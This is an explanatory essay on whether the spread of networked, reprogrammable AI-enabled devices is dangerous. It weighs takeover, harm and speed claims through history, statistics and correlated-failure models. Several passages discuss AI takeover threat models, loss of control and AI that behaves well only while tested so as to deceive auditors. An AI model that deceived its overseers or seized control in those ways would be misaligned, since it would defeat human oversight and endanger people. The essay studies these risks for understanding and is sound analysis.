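# Is it a risk that AI-enabled technology is everywhere? Ubiquity, rapid spread and harm without an AI takeover

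## What the question is and the terms it uses

AI-enabled technology is any product or service that depends on artificial intelligence for some of its functions. It is now in phones, cars, offices, hospitals and kitchens. People who study its risks disagree about whether its spread is a danger apart from those posed by particular products.

Early in the twentieth century, a household could buy a single electric motor to power its chores. The 1918 Sears, Roebuck catalogue listed a "Home Motor" at $8.75, with attachments for churning, grinding, fanning and beating eggs. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, describes this in The Technium's *Increasing Ubiquity*, then counts twenty motors in the room where he is writing, including five hard disks, three tape recorders, a clock and a pump for the floor heating. Each motor does one job. The one in the clock turns the hands, and the clockmaker cannot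 give it another job without sending someone to the house to alter the clock.

The other house is full of connected devices. Samsung confirmed to Fortune (2025) that a software update would put advertisements on the screens of some Family Hub refrigerators that people in the United States had already bought. These refrigerators cost at least $1,799. According to TechRadar's *Samsung launches ads on its smart fridges*, an on-screen notice invited owners to accept the update, and they could turn the advertisements off in a settings menu. The refrigerator's apps can also be set to update automatically, in which case, Samsung explains, any new versions install at seven in the morning. If the door lock, thermostat, speaker and car all update this way, their makers can change overnight what a large part of the house does. Advertisements on a refrigerator are a nuisance, but a change to a few million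 door locks could spread by the same kind of route.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls ubiquitous AI dangerous may be making any of three claims, and good evidence for one may not support another.

The *takeover claim* is that ubiquity makes it more likely that AI systems will one day seize control from people. Ubiquity could widen what a system can reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) answers the remark that AI is "just software" by pointing out that a model has fewer ways to act directly without outside tools than when it is connected to operational systems. Ubiquity may also make systems harder to remove. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects the savvier AI agents to work their way into power grids, financial systems and people's private lives, which would leave people less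 able to switch them off. Both effects would give AI systems more opportunity to take control, but the takeover claim also requires that they have some reason to do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds that reason in goals that do not match human interests. Putting AI in more everyday devices does not give it such goals.

The *harm claim* is that ubiquity is dangerous even if no AI ever tries to take over. If every pharmacy in a country orders its stock through one AI service, a bad update to that service can empty the shelves without any person or AI intending it. The harm can also be slower. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales mentions the possibility that AI in ever more settings makes the world so complex that people struggle to understand it or shape what happens, but he sets this aside to write about takeover. *Reframing AI Loss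 of Control* (2026) focuses on that possibility, arguing that control comes in degrees and that people can lose some of it without any AI gaining it.

The *speed claim* is that rapid spread is dangerous, however far the technology eventually spreads. If two medicines have the same rare side effect, the one that spreads faster may well do more damage, even if far fewer people take it. For example, one might reach half the population over thirty years, giving doctors time to notice the side effect among early patients and change the dose, while the other reaches a twentieth of the population in a month, before anyone has checked for side effects. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) applies similar reasoning when it compares AI with nuclear technology. Both can do irreversible harm, but fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once released,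 so the people who govern AI have to work at "software speed".

Somebody can accept the speed claim and dismiss takeover as a fantasy, or fear takeover from a single system in one laboratory and worry very little about AI in refrigerators. Different historical cases therefore test different claims. Electric motors are everywhere but took decades to spread, so they are a fair test of the harm claim and a poor test of the speed claim.

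### Takeover, and losing control without one

*Takeover* means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes, in a way people cannot reverse. Bales requires that the AI systems actively seize power, and he treats separately the case of a group of people who use AI to seize power over everybody else. Other definitions include irreversibility, such as one collected in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which describes AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

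*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that get round or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing so or because they trust the results. Similarly, a building manager who forges the deeds, changes the locks and cannot be evicted by any court has taken over the building. If the owners have left everything to him for so long that none of them knows where to turn off the water, they have also lost control of it, but he has taken nothing from them. Because "loss of control" can cover both kinds of case, an estimate of its likelihood is not necessarily an estimate of the likelihood of takeover.

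### What a device can do, and who can change it

A *function* is something a device can do. One function of a refrigerator is keeping milk cold, and some models now have another, showing advertisements. An *actuator* is a part that acts on the physical world, such as a motor, a valve or a lock. Most people own more actuators than they realize. In Scientific American (1991), the computer scientist Mark Weiser reported that the shop manual of a typical car listed twenty-two motors and twenty-five solenoids (coils that push or pull a metal rod), which start the engine, clean the windscreen and lock the doors.

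A device is *networked* if it can receive instructions from distant machines and send data to them, like a doorbell that shows the caller's face on a phone at the office. Weiser expected the computers in light switches, thermostats, stereos and ovens to join a single ubiquitous network, and in many homes they have. A device is *reprogrammable* if somebody can give it a new function by changing only its software, as Samsung did with the refrigerator. A device can have one property without the other. A programmable pocket calculator takes new programs but has no connection to other machines, while a simple remote-controlled plug may work from a phone on another continent but only switch on and off. The Home Motor of 1918 was neither networked nor reprogrammable, but it was versatile because a family could buy attachments that gave it new functions.

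The *installed base* is the stock of devices of a given kind already in use. It includes every Family Hub refrigerator now in a kitchen, but not those still in a warehouse. With an ordinary machine, an improvement or a defect in the latest model spreads only as people replace their old ones, which takes years for refrigerators. When the installed base is networked and reprogrammable, the maker can alter machines it sold long ago.

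This matters mainly because software can give a computer an entirely new job. Nearly every earlier machine was limited to the job it was built for. Even the Jacquard loom of the early nineteenth century, which took its patterns from punched cards, could only weave a different cloth when given new cards. A computer's circuits carry out a few very simple operations on stored numbers, such as copying a number, adding two together, or comparing two and jumping to a different instruction depending on the result. The numbers can stand for prices, sounds, chess positions or the angle of a steering wheel. The instructions are stored numbers too, so anyone who can overwrite them can replace the machine's behaviour altogether. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one machine of this general type can carry out any computation that any other can, given enough memory and time.

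A device's hardware still limits what new software can make it do. An update can't make a refrigerator fold laundry, because it has no arms, but it might make one with a microphone start recording, or stop the compressor if software controls it. For any device, the question is therefore what the worst software someone could load would be able to do with its sensors and actuators.

AI has also changed how much work a new function takes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality". On the lower rungs, a programmer works out the logic of each task by hand. Machine learning replaces that step with a collection of examples, and large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, have made a translation program fairly trivial to build. Narayanan and Kapoor add that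 the effort has not fallen in the same way where mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is hard, as with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop.

### AI agents, open-weight models and the state of things in late 2026

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools or machines. Agents are now a consumer product. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced personal agents called "dots" in September 2026, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes what they do. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which waits for somebody to type, a dot is always on. It detects changes in the user's email and calendar that the user may have missed, and browses websites on its own remote computer. With permission, it signs in to the user's accounts, and it can pay for purchases once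 the user confirms each payment.

An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers set during training, are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. A student can download a small one to a gaming computer and use it offline. The publisher can release a corrected version but cannot make the student install it. A company that runs a model on its own servers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, can improve or worsen it for every user at once.

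ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026. *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* (Goron, 2026) reports a broader measure, Microsoft's estimate that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) in the second quarter of that year. Microsoft scales such estimates up from usage data on its own platforms, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), so the figure is unlikely to be accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

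### From invention to ubiquity

*Ubiquity* means that a technology is present in most places, households or organisations, as light switches are. Kelly suggests that cotton cloth, iron blades, plastic bottles, paper and radio signals may have spread worldwide, though he thinks no technology ever quite reaches everybody. He also thinks that a technology's effects change with how many of it there are. A thousand cars give their owners mobility and some adventure, while a billion cars produce suburbs, parking problems and traffic jams, which nobody could have discovered by inspecting one car.

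A technology goes through several stages before it is ubiquitous, and people tend to merge them when they talk loosely about AI "spreading". Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four. *Invention* is the development of a new method, such as the large language model. *Innovation* is the making of a product from that method, such as a program that writes up a doctor's notes. *Adoption* is the decision of a person or an organisation to use the product, as when one medical practice starts dictating notes to it. *Diffusion* is the wider process by which the technology spreads through a population of users until most of them have it or the spread stalls. These stages can run at very different speeds, so a year of startling inventions may change nothing in medical practices.

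Diffusion can be measured in more than one way. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, distinguishes in its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* between the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a country and how intensively people use it after that. A country whose only telephone is in the post office has the technology but makes little use of it.

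Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish availability from use. They grant that digital technology can reach billions of devices at once, but people need time to change their habits and organisations need time to change their workflows, so a product available to everybody may have few serious users at first. This distinction is harder to apply to updates of products people already own. Owners of the Family Hub refrigerator had already chosen it when an update added advertisements, and all they could decide then was whether to accept a notice on the screen. Where updates install automatically, owners don't make even that decision.

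### The three positions and where they part

Some argue that the spread of AI-enabled technology is no danger in itself, because people have lived among ubiquitous machines for generations without any machine taking over. Others reply that today's devices are networked and reprogrammable, so one change can alter millions of them at once. Security technologist Bruce Schneier's *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* (Schneier on Security, 2016) likens connected devices to a single robot, because together they have sensors, computing power and actuators. A third view is that rapid spread can do grave harm even if no AI ever takes over.

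Narayanan and Kapoor hold a view close to the objection but would not accept all of it. They expect AI to remain a tool under human control, but they still take accidents, misuse and arms races seriously.

Whether the objection or the reply is stronger depends largely on what share of the devices in use a single change can reach, who can make that change, and whether those devices have actuators that can hurt people or mostly have screens. It also depends on whether people could still switch the systems off or manage without them for a week. Past failures are relevant evidence, because connected machines have already failed together on a large scale and we can check how quickly people recovered.

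The third view depends on AI's functions coming into use faster than earlier technologies did, or on harm not having to wait for use in the way that benefits do. A factory gains from a new tool only after its staff have learned to work with it, but a faulty update can stop the factory on the day it arrives. The view also requires security patches, laws and ordinary experience to spread more slowly than the functions they guard against. If they spread just as fast, most of the danger from speed disappears.

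## The objection: machines have long been everywhere and have not taken over

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had recently read Darwin's *Origin of Species* and wanted to apply its ideas to machines. He observed that machines had advanced from the lever to the engine room of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, far faster than any plant or animal had evolved. People kept adding devices that let machines regulate themselves, and Butler expected self-regulation to do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He also observed that more people every day spent their working lives tending machines. He concluded that machines would eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and that only the date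 was uncertain.

Butler imagined that machines would keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, and would treat them well because they would need people to feed and repair them and build new ones. That dependence would last until machines could reproduce without help, which he thought was a long way off. Even so, he recommended destroying every machine immediately, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

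Butler kept changing his mind about this for years. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes an 1865 letter in which he treated machines as extensions of the human body that could improve the species, and his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which they live off people like parasites. Many other writers took up the theme. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, physically feeble, while a global Machine looks after them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), factory robots revolt. Outside fiction, Alan Turing warned the public in 1951 to expect intelligent machines to take control eventually (Vold and Harris, 2021, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*).

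An objector can accept that dependence on machines has grown much as Butler predicted, and that a modern city would be in serious trouble if it lost its electricity for a week. Yet 163 years after his letter, there is no sign that power grids or water pumps control anyone. People can evidently depend on a machine for generations without coming under its control.

Butler set no date, so a defender can always say that the time has not come, but a forecast that can't be proved wrong deserves less weight. His remark about reproduction offers a better defence. Machines still can't make more of themselves without people, so the case he worried about most has never come up. Software probably comes closest. In May 2026 the blogger oliviahelens reported in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, had written about 90% of its own code. But the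 chips it runs on still depend on miners, engineers and electricians.

### From history to an argument about AI

Someone who wants to draw a lesson about AI from this history might put it as follows:

1. Societies have absorbed engines, electricity, microprocessors and the internet, all of which became ubiquitous or nearly so.
2. None of these technologies took control of humanity's future.
3. AI-enabled technology is similar to them in the respects that matter for takeover.
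4. Therefore, the ubiquity of AI-enabled technology creates no special danger of takeover.

The fact that machines have long been everywhere without taking over doesn't show that widespread technology is safe in general, though people often draw that conclusion. Cars have not taken over, but road crashes kill more than a million people a year.

Most of the dispute is over whether AI is similar to earlier machines. The fact that those machines have not taken over is weak evidence for this unless we also know why they haven't. For the steam engine, we do know: it has no aims, makes no plans and stops when nobody stokes it. The objection is much stronger if something comparable keeps AI under human control, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think something does.

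### Intelligence, power and control

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool with enormous consequences, like electricity and the internet. They think people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, worry about intelligence when they should worry about power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people have gained it mainly by making tools. A surgeon's brain is much like a Stone Age hunter's, but her tools let her replace a heart valve. If AI is one more tool, each improvement in it adds to what people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

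They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and controlling it to take up a growing share of everyone's work. Engines already do far more physical labour than people do, and many people now run them for a living. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference extend the comparison to a time when most tasks consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

This need not mean approving every action, which would lose most of the benefit. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, and step in when it behaves oddly. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that a system will have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential ones. For example, nobody will put a purchasing system in charge of a factory if it has already ordered far too many paper clips.

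One reply is that intelligence and power have generally gone together. Presidents may not be the cleverest people alive, oliviahelens argues, but they hire the physicists. Comparing AI with "people plus AI" also seems unfair, since any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the team. Chess is an awkward precedent for such teams. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he promoted teams of one human and one computer, which he said would beat the strongest computer playing alone, but by about 2013 the human had nothing to add.

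Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but think that few real-world tasks resemble it. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On forecasting, oliviahelens cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. That would cast some doubt on the prediction, although matching people is not the same as outperforming them. The evidence on persuasion is less direct. In one experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the other person, but people have little to lose by changing their minds in a debate.

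The idea of probation has problems too. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very rapidly. The paper describes how the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and ranted for hours. X took it down briefly and then put it back, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Hospitals may be more careful, but the group expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace.

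A system that behaves well only while it is being tested could pass any probation. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem to work on during development and after release. The AI Futures Project compares it to espionage, pointing out that the CIA no doubt has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. The group accepts that auditing and monitoring are valuable for AI of roughly human ability, but doubts that they will work for AI much beyond that level. Engines never tried to deceive their inspectors, so their history can't settle this disagreement.

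### What Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor correct some readers who took "normal" to mean that there was nothing to worry about. They count cars and social media as normal technologies, though both had effects on society that hardly anyone predicted. They add that AI companions and "AI psychosis" have already surprised most observers.

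They also say that rapid improvement in AI would not by itself change their minds, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in laws, institutions and people's decisions. The system can't remove these limits by improving its own design. For example, a program that doubled its own intelligence would still have no licence to practise medicine. They think people can control AI without first solving *alignment*, the problem of giving AI goals that match human values, and that controlling it this way does not look particularly hard. In a footnote, though, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

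Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor signed a joint statement with their counterparts from *AI 2027*, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* side thinks takeover is a serious possibility, so its agreement is a real concession to the objector. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in turn that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, it will not be normal at all.

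The signatories also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Nobody gives that advice about electric motors. The normal-technology view therefore fits the numbered argument above poorly, because it makes safety depend on precautions that people have to keep taking.

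One can also accept the view about economics but reject it about risk, as the journalist Derek Thompson roughly does. He agrees that AI has affected jobs slowly so far, but thinks its unexpected new abilities make it fundamentally different from earlier technologies and justify extraordinary measures. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

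### Whether AI has access to enough of the world

In 2023 some sceptics could argue more simply that AI lacked the ability and access to do serious damage. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, by a researcher at UMass Boston's Applied Ethics Center, considers an AI that shuts down phone networks and traffic lights so that nobody else can get a table at a popular restaurant. The researcher dismissed this as science fiction because AI could not plan such a thing and had no "autonomous access" to enough critical infrastructure to do that kind of damage.

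The claim about planning is out of date, since AI agents now carry out tasks with many steps. The claim about access has held up somewhat better. As evidence that AI already influences consequential decisions, oliviahelens cites its wide use in the American armed forces and the Pentagon's request to use Anthropic's best model for "all lawful purposes". These examples show soldiers getting access to AI, which is different from AI getting unsupervised access to weapons or power stations. But they do show how quickly commanders could give AI that access if they chose to.

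As AI spreads into more devices and organisations, it usually gains access to more of them, so lack of access becomes a weaker reason for calm. A system able to break into a utility's computers would also not need anyone to grant it access.

### Zero takeovers in twenty-four technologies

The objector may rely on the historical record rather than on how AI works. A *general-purpose technology* is one that, like steam power, finds uses across much of the economy and transforms it. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 in *Economic Transformations* (2005), from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, and none of these technologies has taken over.

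How much does this tell us about the next one? Suppose that each of these technologies had the same chance, *p*, of ending in takeover, and that the outcomes were independent. The chance of seeing no takeovers in 24 cases is then (1 − *p*)^24. If *p* were 3%, a clean record would occur about half the time. If *p* were 10%, it would occur about 8% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives

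*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117,

or about 12%. If *p* were any higher, a record as clean as ours would turn up less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound.

The risk could be far below the upper bound, or even zero. Someone who initially considered every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely would, after 24 technologies without a takeover, put the chance of takeover from the twenty-fifth at 1 in 26, or about 4%. Most people would not board an aeroplane with a 4% chance of crashing. The objector would need 299 technologies without a takeover to bring the upper bound below 1%. With only the four in the numbered argument, the bound is 53%.

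The upper bound on the risk of a takeover depends heavily on what one counts. There are many billions of individual machines, but they provide far fewer independent tests, because a million motors of the same design all fail to take over for the same reason. Counting the 163 years since Butler's letter gives an upper bound of 1.8% a year, which compounds to 60% over fifty years.

All of these figures depend on treating AI as a random draw from the same class as the wheel, writing and the railway. But people could tell without statistics that the wheel would not seize power. If the earlier technologies were safe because they had no goals and could not plan, we learn little about a technology that can plan by adding more of them to the list. The two sides disagree about whether AI is like those earlier technologies.

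Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Any case belongs to many classes, and those classes can have very different records. AI is a general-purpose technology, and no earlier one has taken over. But AI may also become a newcomer more capable than the species in charge, and the last such newcomer, humans, harmed many other animals. According to oliviahelens, earlier technologies complemented human thought while AI emulates it, so AI may need its own category. Taken to its limit, reasoning from the failure of past predictions of upheaval would rule out any change bigger than those we have already seen.

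In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise people who put probabilities on AI catastrophe, because they think AI risk has no useful reference class. Their criticism also weakens any objection based on the record of past technologies, since if past events can't support an estimate of 10%, they can't support an estimate of zero either. It doesn't defeat Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument, which rests mainly on how people can control AI.

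Base rates still have some value. The AI Futures Project recalls an article from early March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted people who extrapolated the growth of the new coronavirus with "base-raters", who thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes that fast. The base-raters were wrong about the pandemic, but the group admits they would have been right about the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. Its members reply that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain of safety. That seems right to me as a rule for decisions, though it gives no evidence that AI is dangerous.

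### The people who could not be counted

The historical record has another flaw, which would remain even if AI were an ordinary technology. If a takeover killed everybody, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone alive to count fatal takeovers will therefore find none, whether such events are very rare or fairly common. Similarly, a survey of living skydivers would find none who had died because a parachute failed, however often parachutes fail.

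In the calculation, a living observer is certain to find a clean record whatever the value of *p*, so finding one gives no reason to prefer a low value to a high one. Some philosophers disagree and hold that our existence is itself some evidence that the risk was low. Either way, the problem affects only takeovers that leave no witnesses. Under Butler's gentle domestication, plenty of people would be around to notice it, and failed takeovers would leave traces too. We have found no such traces among steam engines or power grids. We also know how those machines work, and that knowledge does not depend on our having survived them.

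Vold and Harris conclude that arguments about unprecedented catastrophes have to be theoretical. The question is then what could cause a takeover, and whether ubiquity would contribute to it.

### Takeover without ubiquity, and ubiquity without takeover

Vold and Harris reconstruct the usual case for takeover as a series of steps, none of which is about how many people or devices use AI. In their version, it is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence, and people may be unable to control it. A system's capability does not determine its goals, so its goals could conflict with human values. Whatever its final goals, it is also likely to adopt intermediate goals that harm human interests. It is therefore possible to build an AI system that threatens humanity's existence. Each step is open to dispute, and the conclusion is only about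 what is possible.

A technology does not have to be everywhere to take over. The scenario that worries the AI Futures Project depends mostly on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military. It could unfold in a country where every refrigerator and car was as simple as those of 1980. Ubiquity alone is also not enough for a takeover. Electric motors, for example, are everywhere but have no goals.

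Still, a cause can matter without being necessary or sufficient. Most smokers never get lung cancer, and some people who have never smoked do, but smoking greatly raises the risk. Ubiquity could likewise contribute to a takeover. In Vold and Harris's discussion of how a fairly narrow AI system might start improving itself out of control, the system needs enough capacity to change the real world. A system that already had dangerous goals and abilities might gain that capacity through millions of connected locks, vehicles and pumps. The fact that earlier machines have not taken over does not rule this out, because none of them could have used those devices.

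The objection defeats one common but careless argument, that AI will end up in charge because it is getting into everything. Motors also got into everything, without taking over. Anyone who believes that AI is different has to say which property makes it so and show that real systems have it. Being unprecedented is not enough, because electricity was unprecedented too.

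## The reply: networked devices can be given new functions all at once

People who think AI-enabled devices differ from motors usually point out that many of the devices are networked and reprogrammable. Modernising one household object a step at a time helps show how much difference this makes.

### A thermostat in six steps

A typical thermostat of 1960 contained a strip of two metals that bent as the room cooled, closing a switch that started the boiler. It had no other function. Anyone who wanted to turn off the heating on a whole street had to get into every house. The design might have a fault, but nobody could add a new one to the design once the thermostats were in people's homes.

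If a small computer replaces the strip, the thermostat can keep a schedule, and someone standing in the hallway can change it. A malicious person still has to visit each house to do so. But thousands of thermostats now contain identical instructions, so a mistake about leap years could turn off the heating in all those houses on the same 29 February, even without a network.

The owner of an internet-connected thermostat can turn on the heating from the train, and a stranger with the password can too. A stranger who finds a flaw in the maker's login system can do it in every house that has one of the maker's connected thermostats. The stranger can still only turn the heating up or down, but doing that in many houses at once may be enough to cause trouble. If 100,000 thermostats control two-kilowatt electric heaters, switching all the heaters on together adds 200 megawatts to the load on the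 power grid, which also affects people who don't own one of these thermostats.

The next model has a motion sensor and a microphone, and it can unlock the front door for guests. An intruder can find out more with each added sensor and do more with each added actuator. A burglar could use the motion sensors to find empty houses and then unlock their front doors.

Without a central update channel, an intruder or a faulty command can only use functions that the maker built into the device. An update channel removes that limit, because the maker can replace the whole program in every house and add functions that nobody had thought of when the owners bought the device. A thief with the maker's credentials can do the same, and so can a programmer by mistake.

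Finally, an AI model could control the devices. A language model can take an instruction such as "keep the bills down" and work out the steps. Someone who wants to misuse a million thermostats then needs less skill, and can have the model treat each house differently, whereas a human operator might have managed only one crude command for all of them. The model can also misunderstand an instruction in the same way everywhere. For the first time, the system giving the orders could also pursue a plan of its own.

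Most of the reach in this example comes from the network and the update channel, and it would exist even without language models. Conversely, a phone that runs an open-weight model offline is AI-enabled, but nobody can change it remotely. Counting AI-enabled products is therefore a poor way to measure this danger.

### Dishwashers, vaccines and paper

It is uncertain how many household objects will go through all these steps. Zenil (2017), in *Reprogramming Matter, Life, and Purpose*, describes the dishwasher as a silly box that hardly senses anything, but expects almost everything people use to contain a general-purpose processor by 2065. He and his colleagues also found that almost any computer program can be made to imitate others if it starts from the right initial conditions, so even a simple device may be more adaptable than it looks. This result concerns what programs can do in principle,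 and doesn't give anyone access to a household device.

Kevin Kelly's essay in The Technium gives a reason to expect computing to keep spreading. Some technologies limit themselves. A perfect smallpox vaccine leaves no need for another, and artificial hearts would become pointless if doctors could keep natural ones healthy. Kelly contrasts these with open-ended technologies, such as communication and computation, which make further technologies possible and so create more uses for themselves. He considers the mind the most open-ended technology, and observes that people have never called an invention smart enough.

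This usefully corrects arguments that list vaccines, motors and computers together as harmless ubiquitous things. But Kelly also credits paper with opening up new possibilities, including cheap writing, printing and money, and nobody can remotely rewrite the paper in a stranger's desk. Open-endedness helps to explain why computers are so widespread, but the danger in the thermostat example comes from somebody being able to change the devices after they are installed.

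### Schneier's robot and who controls it

Bruce Schneier called the robot made of connected devices the "World-Sized Web". In a 2016 essay on Schneier on Security, he expected it to be mostly benign and to have no single mind, so the essay does not predict an AI takeover. Companies and governments would control large parts of it, and ordinary people small parts. It would enrich the owners of its components, help totalitarian governments and give criminals new methods. Its overall behaviour would be unpredictable because so many parts would interact.

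He returned to the idea in December 2023, in *Trusted and Trustworthy AI* on Schneier on Security. Language models had improved the robot's thinking, and he expected companies to start connecting them to sensors and actuators in 2024, first to handle emails, refunds and travel bookings. Later, he thought, a household's AI would negotiate with the power company over when to charge the car. Factories would order their own supplies, manage their own money and call in people for repairs. One central system would drive all the driverless cars so they could brake together.

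The easy part of this forecast has largely come true, since personal agents now read email and pay for purchases. The central pilot matters less than it may seem, because cars of the same make get their software from the same company even if each car does its own driving.

In 2023, Schneier worried mainly about who controls such systems. He compared the situation to all the lawyers in an industry working for the same agency. The comparison with a robot is weakest here, because a robot normally has one controller, while thousands of companies control connected devices. The size of the whole network is therefore a poorer measure of the risk than the size of the largest part that one company, intruder or mistake can change.

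*Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) explains that a flaw in such a part can expose every device that uses it. Security engineers call such a flaw a class break. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has opened one door and must start again on the next. But someone who finds a flaw in a brand of electronic hotel lock can make a card that opens every door fitted with it, and can publish the method for people with no skill. If the locks are online, that person might open them all at once. Schneier compares the old kind of risk to burglaries and house fires, which strike different houses at different times, and the new kind to floods and earthquakes, which either strike the whole town or don't happen.

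### The average day and the worst day

Suppose a country has a million smart locks, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, 1,000 locks fail each day. If they fail independently, the number of failures is between 900 and 1,100 on nearly every day, so locksmiths can plan for them. If instead all the locks depend on one system and fail only when it does, the average is still 1,000 a day, but no locks fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the other day a million households can't use their front doors.

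The case in between requires a measure of how far failures go together. The correlation ρ is 0 if learning that one lock has failed gives no information about another, and 1 if the two always fail together. For *N* devices, each with a chance *p* of failing, the variance of the number of failures is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from the average, is the square root of this.

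The formula follows from counting each device that fails as 1 and each that works as 0. Each of these numbers has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so *N* of them contribute *Np*(1 − *p*), which is the total variance when failures are independent. When failures are correlated, each device also has a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*) with each of the *N* − 1 others, which adds *N*(*N* − 1)ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With a million locks, *N*(*N* − 1) is about a trillion, so even a tiny correlation can add more variance than all the locks' individual variances combined. Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures, which is the sum of the devices' separate chances of failing.

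| How a million locks depend on shared systems | ρ (average over pairs) | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Locks lost when one shared system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared systems | 0 | 1,000 | 32 | none |
| A tenth share one system, the rest are independent | 0.01 | 1,000 | 3,160 | 100,000 |
| Ten systems of equal size | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Two systems of equal size | 0.5 | 1,000 | 22,300 | 500,000 |
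| One system | 1 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 1,000,000 |

If a tenth of the locks share one system, the correlation between the failures of any two locks is 0.01. An engineer who looked at two locks would never notice it, but it makes the standard deviation a hundred times larger. Even the standard deviation understates the worst day. When all the locks share one system, the number of failures on the day they fail is about 32 standard deviations above the average.

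The timing matters because a million failures in one day usually do far more harm than 1,000 failures a day for 1,000 days. Repairers, spare parts and helpful neighbours are limited. Schneier made this point about cars in an interview with SecureWorld. Cars break down irregularly, a few at a time, and there are enough repair shops for that, but not for every car breaking down at once.

Sharing can also change *p*, which the table holds fixed. A large supplier may be able to afford better testing. If one shared system failed on one day in 10,000, the average would drop to 100 failures a day. The day when everything fails at once would come about once in 27 years instead of once in three, but it would be just as bad. Schneier expects something similar of driverless cars, which he thinks will be much safer than human drivers until they suddenly aren't.

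Attackers, however, may make *p* rise with the size of the system. Unlike a flood, an attacker studies the defences, and will prefer a flaw that opens a million locks to one that opens ten. The more devices share a system, the more effort people will put into breaking it.

### From one operating system to one AI model

Farmers who plant a single variety of a crop risk losing all of it to one disease. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied this idea of monoculture to Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The paper's publisher was a trade association that had argued against Microsoft during its antitrust case, but the reasoning does not depend on which company is dominant. The paper distinguished spare capacity from variety. A hospital with two identical computers can carry on when a disk breaks in one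 of them. But a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can get into both if it can get into one, so carrying on after a worm attack requires a different kind of computer.

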